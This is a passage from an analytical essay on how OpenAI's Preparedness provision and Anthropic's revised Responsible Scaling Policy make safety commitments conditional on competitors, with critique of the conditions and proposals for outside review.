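Without common standards, both OpenAI and Anthropic have written safety rules that depend on what their competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025), OpenAI would first "rigorously confirm" that the risk landscape had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

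The reasoning seems to be that strict safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous help from a competitor's model. But without safeguards, OpenAI's model could still add to the harm by reaching more people or doing things the competitor's model can't. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism.

OpenAI's conditions make the provision stronger than the limits in Hafenbrädl and Woike's experiments, because OpenAI can't secretly relax its safeguards without violating it. But OpenAI judges whether the conditions are met, and it would do so just after a competitor had released a powerful system. Someone who wants to respond quickly has a reason to find the competitor's safeguards inadequate. If two companies had such a provision and each mistakenly believed the other was less careful, both could relax their safeguards while each thought it was still the safer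 one.

OpenAI may change the provision. It began rewriting the framework after the attack on Hugging Face, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In November, the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage of development and release. OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

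#### Anthropic's conditional pledge

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keeping the risk from its models at an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force from July 8 separates what the company will do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

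The main reason Anthropic gives is that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that one-sided commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another justification: under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability could trigger very costly measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

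Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises delays in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Roughly, these are models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

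Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless or secretive competitor, which is when the pressure to hurry is greatest. The second promise is especially hard to trigger. If Anthropic had four such competitors, each with an independent 80 percent chance of providing strong evidence of its safety, all four would do so only 41 percent of the time. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies and will have to use its "best judgment".

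Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, even when it has not promised to, and it later postponed the pretraining of its next model. But this freedom does not protect against competitive arousal, because an excited leader can choose not to pause.

The earlier pledge was also less binding than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes "significant responsibility" for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The post acknowledges that many readers had nevertheless seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast".

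A conditional promise can be better than an absolute one that a company will abandon under pressure. If the company writes the conditions down in advance, employees and outsiders can at least check its decision against them. Anthropic's policy contains such conditions. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. This process makes it harder to rewrite the policy in a burst of excitement, but it gives less protection against a hasty judgment that an existing condition no longer applies, for example because Anthropic has lost its lead.

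Both companies could make some of that judgment when they are under less pressure. Anthropic could estimate its lead every month and, after a competitor's announcement, keep using the last estimate made before it unless an outside reviewer agreed that the announcement had changed the lead. OpenAI could wait two weeks after a competitor's release before relaxing any safeguard, and have an outside reviewer confirm that the competitor's safeguards were weaker. However, that reviewer would need access to the competitor's system and internal tests, which the competitor would have little reason to grant.
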